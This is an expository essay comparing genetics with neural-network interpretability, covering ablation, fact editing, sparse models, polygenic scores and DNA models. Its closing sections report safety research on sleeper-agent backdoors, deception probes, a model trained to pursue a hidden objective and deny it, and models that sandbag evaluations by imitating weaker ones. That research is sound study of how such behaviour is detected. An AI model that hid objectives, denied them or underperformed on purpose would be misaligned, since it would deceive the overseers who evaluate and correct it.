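Networks compensate for damage, as zebrafish do. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million weights, completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". They found a few attention heads that copy the right name, Mary, to the end of the sentence. When they ablated these heads, the model's preference for the right name fell by only about 5 percent, because other heads that had done little before now copied the name.

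Fish have had millions of years of damaged genes in which to evolve a response. Nobody removed heads from GPT-2 in this way during training, so its ability to cope needs a different explanation. Part of it is simple arithmetic. Before each layer reads the activations, the network rescales them to a standard size. Suppose the direction for "Mary" has a strength of 9, of which one head supplies 6, and everything else has a strength of 4 at right angles to it. After rescaling, "Mary" has a strength of

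$$\frac{9}{\sqrt{9^2+4^2}}\approx 0.91$$

Without the head, one might expect a third of that, 0.30. But the total has shrunk too, so the network divides by a smaller number:

$$\frac{3}{\sqrt{3^2+4^2}}= 0.60$$

In this example, rescaling compensates for about half of the loss. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda found in 2024 that in real models it could restore up to 30 percent of a head's direct effect. Callum McDougall and colleagues described another cause of compensation, a late head that lowers the score of words that earlier layers already predict. If a researcher ablates an earlier head that predicts a word, the late head suppresses that word less, so the measured loss understates the earlier head's contribution. Lindsey and colleagues noticed late features in Claude that suppress "Austin" where it is the likely next word. These may have a similar effect, though the team were unsure of their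 function.

So a small effect doesn't show that a part is unimportant. A large effect can also mislead, as Hu and colleagues illustrate with songbirds. Suddenly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain stops its song, but after permanent damage to the same region the song comes back. The sudden silencing had disrupted other regions that could function without the silenced one. Ablation in a network is always sudden, because the weights have no chance to adjust.

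Testing parts together helps. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice in which researchers briefly silenced the planning area on one side of the brain. Its activity soon recovered its pattern. When the researchers silenced both sides, it did not recover in time, which suggests that either side can restore the other. The equivalent for a network is to ablate pairs, but ten million features make

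$$\frac{10^7\times(10^7-1)}{2}\approx 5\times10^{13}$$

or 50 trillion pairs, 250,000 times as many as there are pairs of human genes. At ten runs a second, testing each pair once on one prompt would take about 160,000 years. Fortunately most features are inactive at any moment. Ameisen's team found around a hundred active per word, so a ten-word prompt has about 1,000, which make 500,000 pairs, and one computer could test them all in 14 hours. That is a remarkable thing to be able to do. It covers only one prompt, however, and it leaves out the inactive features that an ablation might wake up.

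### Parts with several jobs

In 2024 Jack Merullo and colleagues compared the heads that a slightly larger GPT-2 uses for the John and Mary sentences with those it uses to name the colour of an object in a list. About 78 percent of the heads were the same. A researcher who has worked out how the model does one task therefore has a start on the next, but the overlap also makes it harder to change one task without affecting the other.

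Features are supposed to avoid this problem but only partly do. One of the "Texas" features in the Dallas graph responds to text about law and government in Texas. Its connection to law is irrelevant to the Dallas question but could matter a great deal in another prompt. Claude's addition features are also active outside arithmetic problems, in contexts that still require adding something up.

### Several explanations for one network

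Geneticists disagree about FTO partly because they can't run every experiment they would like to. In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues avoided that limitation by training networks on tiny logical tasks, small enough to search exhaustively for explanations that pass the field's usual tests. They found that many different circuits reproduced a network's behaviour, and many different algorithms fitted a single circuit. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) summarises the relationship between algorithms and circuits as many-to-many. The researchers already had all the data, so to narrow down the explanations they needed stricter standards for what counts as one.

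The same thing happens in language models. Some researchers have evidence that models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them by a kind of trigonometry. Attribution graphs for addition show features that work like entries in a table, each covering certain combinations of inputs, rather than a helix. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues suspect that transcoders "shatter" such shapes because training rewards them for keeping information but not its geometry. Goodfire's account of how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year also differs somewhat from that of an earlier study.

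The tool can also be biased towards a wrong explanation. *Cross-layer* transcoders let a feature affect every later layer directly, which shortens the paths. In one comparison by Ameisen and colleagues, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for a transcoder confined to single layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a small logical network whose true circuit was known. The transcoder replaced a computation of several steps with a sum of one-step computations that gave the same answers. The usual pressure to keep few features active encouraged this. In the Dallas case, the question was whether the model takes one step or two. A bias towards one step can't easily have produced the Texas step, and the swap to California confirmed that step in the original model. A graph with no intermediate step would be much weaker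 evidence that the model takes only one.

Sun and Toneva ask an easier question, whether two networks share an explanation, whatever it is. For each network, their program makes variants by altering parts that don't affect the task. If two networks work the same way, the internal activations of one network's variants should be as similar to the other network's activations as to those of their own original. They tested this on networks they built by hand to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Some sorted the list and others counted duplicates. On a scale where 1 means the program can't distinguish two networks, a sorting network and a counting network scored 0.01 on average, and networks that sorted in different ways scored 0.43.

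On the John and Mary task, Pythia models of different sizes scored high when compared with one another but low, 0.13 on average, when compared with GPT-2 models. Earlier researchers had found by hand that the two families use different circuits, so the test result was correct. Such a test could let researchers study a small model in place of a large one. For real language models, though, Sun and Toneva relied on those earlier studies to know which parts were safe to alter.

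### Editing a fact

Yudkowsky and Soares warn in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that being able to read an AI's internals doesn't automatically let anyone rearrange them. Research on editing facts tests this most directly. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues used a form of patching to find where GPT models store facts such as the city in which the Eiffel Tower stands. They added noise to the model's representation of the words "Eiffel Tower", restored the original activations one place at a time, and recorded which restorations brought back the right answer. The strongest effects were in the middle layers, at the last word of the name.

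They then edited the weights there. A matrix of weights $W$ can act like a lookup table that turns an input pattern $k$, standing for the tower, into an output pattern standing for what the model knows about it. To make it return a new pattern $v$, one can write

$$W' = W + \frac{(v-Wk)\,k^{\top}}{k^{\top}k}$$

and multiplying by $k$ confirms that $W'k=v$. Meng's version is a refinement of this that protects common inputs. After the edit, the model placed the tower in Rome, even in sentences worded differently.

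A researcher can know where a system stores something without knowing where to change it, or the reverse. In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues tested whether locating a fact in a model shows where to edit it. They edited many facts at many layers of a model with 6 billion weights. The layers where tracing located a fact were no better places to edit it than other layers, and the researchers could often change a fact successfully by editing a different layer. Sickle cell disease is similar, since the approved gene-editing treatment leaves the faulty haemoglobin gene as it is and acts through BCL11A.

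The formula also predicts side effects. For any other input $k_2$, the edit changes the output in proportion to the overlap between $k$ and $k_2$, which is zero only if they are at right angles. In a model like Gemma 2 2B, random directions typically overlap by about 0.02. One edit does little harm at that rate, but unrelated errors accumulate with the square root of their number, and

$$0.02\times\sqrt{2{,}500}=1$$

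so after 2,500 edits the interference with an untouched fact would be about as large as a deliberate edit. Inputs about related subjects overlap much more than random ones.

In 2024 Akshat Gupta and colleagues made a series of edits to models' weights and found that the models forgot gradually at first and then collapsed. Wanli Yang and colleagues reported the same year that a single edit with Meng's method could occasionally ruin a model. Gupta's group traced those sudden failures to a detail of the original code and fixed it, so the failures weren't evidence of a deeper problem. The gradual damage is harder to avoid. AlphaEdit, a 2025 method, confines each change to directions that a sample of existing knowledge doesn't use, which lets a model absorb many more edits.

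An edit can also change too little. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also place it in Italy. Roi Cohen and colleagues tested 5,000 edits in 2023 and found that models often failed to update such consequences. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. In 2025 Yang's group found that success rates near 97 percent in earlier work depended on a test that supplied the correct answer word by word as the model went along. When models had to write the answer themselves, the rate was about 38 percent. Editing a single fact is about the smallest change anyone would want to make to a model, but it still falls short of the fifth level of knowledge, which requires changing one chosen property and nothing else.

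### Decomposing the weights

All these methods look for parts in the activations. Some researchers now try to divide up the weights themselves, which would be closer to finding a network's genes. In January 2025 Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq, Lee Sharkey and others at Apollo Research, a London safety organisation, proposed writing a network's weights as a sum of components, each as simple as possible, with only a few needed for any one input. In their first method, each component was as large as the whole network, so a hundred components took a hundred times the memory. The results were also sensitive to the method's settings.

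A cheaper version followed in June. It writes each matrix as a sum of the simplest possible pieces,

$$W=\sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

and trains a helper network to estimate, for every input, how much each piece matters, from 0 to 1. During training, the program shrinks each piece by a random amount, down to that estimate at most, and requires the output to stay the same. A piece rated 0 may therefore vanish entirely or only partly, in random combination with others. This builds ablation into the search and guards against explanations that work only when everything else is missing.

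Both methods recovered the right parts in toy networks whose workings the researchers knew in advance. In November 2025 Casper Christensen and Logan Riggs extended the second method to GPT-2 small, a real but very small language model, and found parts for concepts such as golf and basketball. These few recognisable parts are far from a complete list.

A coarser division works on larger models. In October 2025, Merullo, Bushnaq and colleagues sorted the weights of a 7-billion-weight model by how sharply the training error responds to changes in them. Removing the components to which the error was least sensitive made the model much worse at reciting passages from its training data but left its logical reasoning mostly intact. Its arithmetic also got worse, so a model may store sums in much the same way as quotations, and edits can't yet target one without damaging the other.

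### Training networks with few connections

Researchers can train networks to be less tangled than ordinary ones, and so easier to read. In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described language models that they trained while keeping nearly all the weights at zero, about 999 in every 1,000 in the sparsest model. Each unit can then connect to only a few others. Unlike a pruned network, such a model has to learn its task with few connections from the start.

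The researchers trained the models on computer code and gave them simple tasks. One was to close quoted text in Python with the same mark that opened it, single or double. They then removed as much of the model as they could without losing the ability, replacing the activations of the removed parts with their averages. The remaining circuit was small enough to describe in full. One unit detects quotation marks, another distinguishes double from single, and an attention head uses the first unit's output to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's output to the end of the text. This circuit could do the task alone, and the model failed without it. Across such tasks, the circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

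One circuit also let the team predict a mistake. The model estimates how deeply a list is nested inside other lists by averaging a signal over the text so far. This average falls as more text comes in, so the team predicted that the model would get the depth wrong in a long list, and it did. Because the prediction came from reading the mechanism, it reaches level four, knowing what a change will do.

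OpenAI estimates that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and use as ordinary models of the same ability. Larger sparse models combined ability with simple circuits better than smaller ones did, but Gao's team had not managed to keep the circuits simple beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Some behaviours of the small models also remained only partly explained, and the detailed descriptions cover only a handful of tasks, so most of each network has not been described.

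The team began linking sparse models to ordinary ones by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with connections that translate between their activations. If that works at scale, the sparse model could serve as a readable stand-in for the dense one, although, as with any transcoder, the two may compute their answers differently. Gao told MIT Technology Review that a fully interpretable model as capable as GPT-3 might be possible within a few years. GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion weights, thousands of times as many as the sparse models whose circuits his team could read.

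## Models that predict without explaining

Gao's team predicted a network's mistake because they had worked out how it measures nesting. Most predictions in genetics and AI come from models fitted to patterns in many examples, without such an explanation. This can be enough. A doctor with a reliable forecast of breast cancer can act on it without knowing how the mutation causes the disease. The lack of an explanation becomes a problem when new cases differ from the old examples, or when someone wants to change the outcome as well as forecast it.

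### Polygenic scores

A polygenic score is a weighted sum of the variants a person carries:

$$S=\sum_j \beta_j x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the number of copies of a given letter at variant $j$, and $\beta_j$ is the effect per copy estimated in an association study. For example, if a person has two copies of a letter with an estimated effect of 0.6 mm of height per copy and one copy of a letter with an estimated effect of −0.4 mm, their score is 0.8 mm. Real scores add up thousands or millions of these terms, and the formula contains no information about what any variant does.

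In 2018 Amit Khera, Sekar Kathiresan and colleagues built a score for coronary artery disease from 6.6 million variants. It identified 8 percent of people as having at least three times the risk of the rest, whereas the 101 variants in Paynter's test had no predictive value. But most people who develop the disease are not in that 8 percent. Aroon Hingorani and colleagues reviewed more than 900 published scores in 2023 and found that, for coronary artery disease, a cut-off that wrongly flags 5 percent of healthy people identifies only about 12 percent of those who will develop the disease. In a group of 1,000 people, 100 of whom will develop it, that cut-off would flag 12 of the 100 and 45 of the other 900.

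The scores are also less accurate for people who differ from the participants in the original studies. Alicia Martin and colleagues found in 2019 that, across 17 traits, scores based mostly on Europeans were about half as accurate for people of East Asian ancestry and less than a quarter as accurate for people of African ancestry. In 2023 Yi Ding, Bogdan Pasaniuc and colleagues showed that accuracy falls gradually with a person's genetic distance from the study's participants, even among Europeans. Hakhamanesh Mostafavi and colleagues reported in 2020 that even within a single ancestry group, accuracy for some traits depended on people's age, sex or social circumstances.

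The losses within families matter most to anyone who wants to use a score to choose an outcome. In 2022 Aysu Okbay and colleagues published a score for education, based on three million people, that predicts 12 to 16 percent of the variance in years of schooling. When they took the parents' scores into account, the effect of a person's own score fell to about 56 percent of its former size. Variance explained goes with the square of the effect, and

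$$0.56^2\approx 0.31$$

so less than a third of the score's predictive power comes from the direct effects of a person's own variants. Parents who used the score to choose among embryos, which differ genetically only as siblings do, would get much less from it than the 12 to 16 percent suggests.

### What AlphaGenome and Evo 2 compute

A polygenic score can't include a variant too rare to have appeared in an association study. Two recent neural networks avoid this limit by working from the DNA sequence itself. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) presents Google DeepMind's model. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) presents a model from a team led by the Arc Institute, a research nonprofit in California.

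| | AlphaGenome | Evo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A million letters of human or mouse DNA | Up to a million letters of DNA from any organism |
| Output | Predicted results of laboratory tests along that DNA, such as how much RNA a cell makes from each stretch | The probability of each of the four letters at the next position |
| Training data | Real results of those tests in human and mouse cells | 9 trillion letters of DNA, with no test results |
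| Score for a variant | Difference between the results predicted with each letter | Difference between the probabilities of the two sequences |

AlphaGenome is in effect a model of ENCODE-style surveys. For human DNA, it predicts 5,930 sets of measurements across many cell types, and it can compare two versions of a sequence in about a second. Avsec's team tested it on parts of the genome held back from training, and it beat the best earlier model in 22 of 24 tests. It also matched or beat the best earlier model in 25 of 26 tests of predicting the effects of variants.

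Some of those tests used variants that probably change the activity of a nearby gene, according to data from human tissues. AlphaGenome's predicted effects had a correlation of 0.49 with the observed ones, up from 0.39 for Borzoi, the previous best model. Most of that correlation comes from correctly predicting the direction of each effect, meaning whether the gene's activity increases or decreases. When the researchers compared only the sizes of the effects, the correlation was 0.10. Direction is still useful to predict, because a drug developer needs to know whether to boost a gene or block it. At a threshold where 90 percent of its predictions of direction were correct, AlphaGenome covered 41 percent of the variants, compared with 19 percent for Borzoi.

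The model can sometimes suggest a mechanism too. Some patients with a type of leukaemia have a small insertion near TAL1, a gene that can drive the cancer. AlphaGenome predicted that the insertion would raise TAL1's activity. The researchers then used it to predict the effect of changing each nearby DNA letter in turn, which showed that the insertion creates a site where a protein called MYB can bind. Laboratory researchers had already discovered this in 2014, so the model had recovered a known mechanism. The analysis also pointed to a second site beside the MYB site, whose role nobody knows.

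Evo 2 learns only which letters tend to follow which, across the genomes of 128,000 organisms by the count in Marrogi and McCarty, in *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes*. To score a variant, a researcher multiplies the model's probabilities for every letter of a sequence, once with the variant and once without, and calculates

$$\log P(\text{with variant})-\log P(\text{without})$$

A strongly negative number means the changed sequence looks unlike those that have survived evolution, which is a reason to suspect that the variant is harmful. The method is a sophisticated version of the conservation estimates used in the ENCODE dispute, and it is likely to share their difficulty in recognizing useful DNA that arose recently.

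Evo 2 works well on BRCA1, a breast cancer gene for which a 2018 laboratory study had measured the effects of more than 3,000 variants. It could separate harmful variants from harmless ones without training on any of them. According to ScienceBlog's *DNA Has a Language*, a small classifier trained on Evo 2's activations did better. Given one harmful and one harmless variant, it picked out the harmful one 95 percent of the time.

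Evo 2 can also write DNA. The team had it generate ten sequences based on a very small bacterial genome, and nearly 70 percent of the genes in them resembled real protein families. Brian Hie, one of the project's leaders, told Marrogi and McCarty that the design lacked some critical elements and would probably not work in a cell. Smaller designs have had some success, and ScienceBlog reports that 16 of 285 designed viruses multiplied and killed their target bacteria. A laboratory that can make and test hundreds of designs can use a 5.6 percent success rate without knowing why the rest failed.

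### Differences between individuals

Avsec's team did not test AlphaGenome on individual people's genomes, a task they call a known weakness of such models. These models learn mainly by comparing different places in one reference genome. They can learn what makes one gene much more active than another, but the same gene's activity may differ between two people because of a single letter among a million.

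In 2023 two groups of researchers tested Enformer, an earlier Google DeepMind model, and found that for many genes, people predicted to have high activity tended to have low activity. Shen (2025), in *AlphaGenome Enhances Personal Gene Expression Prediction but Retains Key Limitations*, repeated the test with AlphaGenome on 300 genes, using DNA and tissue samples from 953 people. AlphaGenome's predictions correlated positively with the measurements in 72 percent of combinations of gene and tissue, compared with 45 percent for Enformer and about 50 percent expected by chance. For one gene, the correlation went from −0.81 with Enformer to +0.82 with AlphaGenome.

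Two older statistical methods did better than either. One was a weighted sum of the variants near each gene, much like a polygenic score, and AlphaGenome clearly beat it in only 218 of about 3,400 combinations. The comparison favours the older methods because Shen fitted them to data from other people in the same collection, while AlphaGenome was trained only on averages. The study is also a preprint by a single author. But it shows that a model can capture a great deal about how DNA controls genes in general and still make worse predictions for individuals than a formula that includes none of that information.

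In one of Shen's cases, AlphaGenome and the other older method, a random forest (which averages many decision trees), predicted the activity of the gene ABI3 about equally well. Both gave the most weight to the same letter. The random forest also relied on a second variant that hardly affected AlphaGenome's prediction, while AlphaGenome relied on two that didn't affect the random forest's. At most one of these accounts of the cell can be right, and we can't choose between them by comparing the models' accuracy.

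### Predicting the effects of changing a gene

A model that could predict the effects of silencing or activating a gene would save researchers a great deal of laboratory work, especially for pairs of genes, because there are so many possible pairs to test. Several groups have trained foundation models for this purpose. These large networks learn general patterns from the gene activity of millions of single cells, and researchers then adapt them to a specific task.

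Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared five foundation models and two other deep networks with some deliberately crude methods. They used an experiment in which researchers had activated 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes in leukaemia cells. The models could learn from all the single genes and half the pairs, and then had to predict the other half. The crude method for a pair simply adds the two separate effects:

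$$\hat y_{AB}=y_A+y_B-y_0$$

where $y_A$ and $y_B$ are the activity of some third gene after each single change, and $y_0$ is its normal activity. All seven networks had larger errors than this sum.

Addition is hard to beat because most effects add up. Out of 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene, the researchers found 5,035, or about 4 percent, where the result differed clearly from the sum. None of the seven deep networks found these exceptions better than a baseline that always predicts no change, although this is where a deep network ought to be most useful. The networks rarely predicted that two genes would reinforce each other, and they were usually wrong when they did.

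For genes that nobody had altered in the training data, the crude method predicted the average effect of all the other alterations. None of the networks consistently beat that either. The average does well partly because altering very different genes often causes the same broad changes in a cell. The best predictor was a simple linear model trained on the same kind of experiment in another cell line, so a modest amount of data from interventions helped more than data on millions of undisturbed cells.

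The four datasets all came from laboratory cell lines, which may not represent ordinary tissue. But Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had asked the networks' developers to check their code, and others soon reported similar results. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) found the same thing at Pfizer in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms*. In *Systema*, simple averages performed about as well as three well-known models across ten datasets.

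Work in 2026 has complicated this result without overturning it. *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* (2026) found that every model tested could roughly reproduce a cell's overall gene activity after a change, which is fairly easy because most genes hardly respond. The models' predictions of how gene activity had changed correlated only modestly with the truth. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* points to newer measures of accuracy on which foundation models do better, and describes the question as unresolved.

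*A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues, October 2026) compared eight methods on six datasets. The best overall was a random forest, rather than a deep network or a linear model. It used the Gene Ontology, a database in which biologists record what each gene is known to do. The same method came second when it instead used a foundation model's internal description of each gene, so the large models do seem to learn something useful. Still, the most accurate predictor relied on what biologists had learned from decades of experiments, which is the kind of understanding that prediction was supposed to replace.

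They also found a flaw in one way of ranking the models. Many models predict a single average result for each altered gene, and the usual software copies it, say, 100 times to match the number of real cells. A statistical test then treats the copies as 100 independent cells with identical results. Panagopoulos and colleagues calculate that this makes the test statistic about 7.6 times too large when the copies are compared with 100 untreated cells. On the affected measure, the winning model changed in 87 percent of comparisons when the researchers counted more genes.

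### Reading a model of the genome

Evo 2 is a neural network trained on genomes. Goodfire, Ho's company, worked with the Arc Institute to train a sparse autoencoder, a tool also used to find features in language models, on Evo 2's activations. Some of the resulting features matched structures that biologists already knew, including protein binding sites and the boundaries between introns and the parts of a gene that cells keep. The boundary features also worked on woolly mammoth DNA.

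Another feature responded to prophages, which are viruses that have inserted themselves into a bacterium's DNA. It also responded to short sequences that bacteria copy from viruses and store as a record of past infections. Evo 2 received no labels, so it apparently learned the relationship between the two from the sequences alone.

*LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliable the prophage feature is on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 known prophages. The feature was active almost exactly where the prophages were in some genomes, but noisy or active in the wrong places in others. It scored 0.64 after some clean-up, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An ordinary classifier trained on Evo 2's activations scored 0.68, and the best conventional program, which looks for known viral genes, scored about 0.79.

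These researchers also found 305 places that at least two DNA models flagged but that were not in any reference list. They checked each by hand for viral genes and judged 22 to be likely prophages and another 92 to be possible ones. Models like these can therefore lead biologists to something new, but the researchers had to examine the DNA itself to learn which suggestions were right.

Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) object in *From Observation to Insight* that interpretability "is about interpreting the model, not the world". A model can predict accurately for reasons unrelated to how the world works, in which case even a perfect explanation of the model would not explain the world. Their clearest example is a network that learned to predict the paths of planets very well, but researchers who examined it found no sign that it had learned Newton's law of gravity.

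Foundation models of cells provide a biological example. In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Kendiukhov (2026) switched off features in two of these models and recorded which later features changed. This established causal links inside the models, many of which made biological sense. One chain ran from detecting damaged DNA to stopping cell division, as happens in real cells. But when he compared the links with experiments in which researchers had silenced the genes, the links predicted the direction of the effect only 56.4 percent of the time, when guessing would be right about half the time. Kendiukhov concludes that the models had learned which genes tend to be active together, not which genes control which.

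Posner and colleagues argue that models should instead be trained to build their predictions from reusable mechanisms. They are promoting their own design for such models, which is still unproven. Their criticism is much less damaging for AI safety than for biology. A biologist studies Evo 2 to learn about DNA, whereas someone checking a chatbot for hidden aims wants to learn about the chatbot itself.

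### Probes as polygenic scores for networks

A linear probe on a language model has the same form as a polygenic score, with activations in place of variants:

$$s=\sum_i w_i a_i + c$$

Once $w_i$ and $c$ have been fitted to labelled examples, such as examples of deception and honesty, the probe can monitor a model as it runs. This adds very little computation because the model has already computed the activations.

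Probes can work surprisingly well. In 2024 Anthropic researchers tested them on "sleeper agents", models that colleagues had trained to behave normally unless the prompt contained a trigger, such as a particular year. They fitted a probe to the difference between the model's activations when it answered yes and when it answered no to questions like "Are you doing something dangerous?" Although they used no examples of the bad behaviour itself, the probe separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. The result is encouraging for detecting harmful behaviour that is too rare to find by testing, though the researchers pointed out that deliberately trained sleeper agents may be easier to detect than a model that became deceptive on its own.

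In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research built a probe to detect deception in Llama 3.3 70B. In their tests, it caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive answers when set to wrongly flag 1 percent of ordinary chats. If deception is rare, most of the answers it flags would still be false alarms. In a million answers of which 100 are deceptive, it would catch about 97 and wrongly flag about 10,000.

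Like polygenic scores, probes can lose accuracy on cases unlike their training data. Google DeepMind researchers reported in January 2026 that probes trained on short prompts failed on very long ones, and they had to redesign the probes before using them to watch for misuse of Gemini. Probes can also learn an accidental clue, such as the question marks in Smith's harmless prompts, much as a badly designed association study would link irrelevant variants to chopstick use. But probes are far easier to fix. A researcher can write new prompts without the clue and retrain the probe the same day, while geneticists who want better scores for African populations have to recruit hundreds of thousands of volunteers.

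### Audits with and without the weights

In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published an experiment that directly tested whether access to a network's internals helps people find something hidden in it. They gave a language model the secret objective of getting high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a chatbot's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores for including chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases and to deny doing so. The model began adding chocolate to unsuitable dishes, and it also exploited biases left out of the second stage of training.

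Four teams who did not know the secret had three days to find it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the data and conversations with the model. The fourth team could only talk to the model, and it failed.

This is weak evidence that the weights explain the result. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail, there was still a one-in-four chance that it would be the fourth team. The teams also differed in skill and methods. Above all, the winners had the training data, which included documents describing the biases, and an outside auditor would rarely have anything so revealing. Separating the effects of the two kinds of access would have required some teams with only the weights and others with only the data.

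Later studies have replaced most of the people with AI agents, so that researchers can repeat an audit many times. Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues released the largest, AuditBench, in February 2026. It has 56 models covering 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. An AI agent investigated each model with different sets of tools. Tools that use a model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only exchange text with the model, especially those that use another AI to write varied prompts. Some tools produced good evidence that the agent failed to use. Models that had learned their behaviour from invented documents were easier to expose than models trained on examples of it, which suggests that the 2025 game was one of the easier cases.

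Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues reached a similar result in October 2025 with models that withheld a fact, such as the user's sex. One of the most effective methods was to write the first few words of the model's answer and let the model continue, which requires no access to the weights. Methods that used the model's internals also uncovered the withheld facts, but were mostly less effective.

A harder test came from the UK's AI Security Institute in December 2025. One team trained some of its models to underperform on purpose during evaluations, and another team tried to identify which ones. Talking to the models was not enough, because the deceptive ones convincingly imitated weaker models. Probes looked more promising but gave unreliable results on models that the first team had altered. Training each model further on a single correct answer did consistently restore the hidden abilities,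 but it also improved some of the honest models, which made them look deceptive. Someone using this method must be able to change the weights but doesn't have to know what any of them do.
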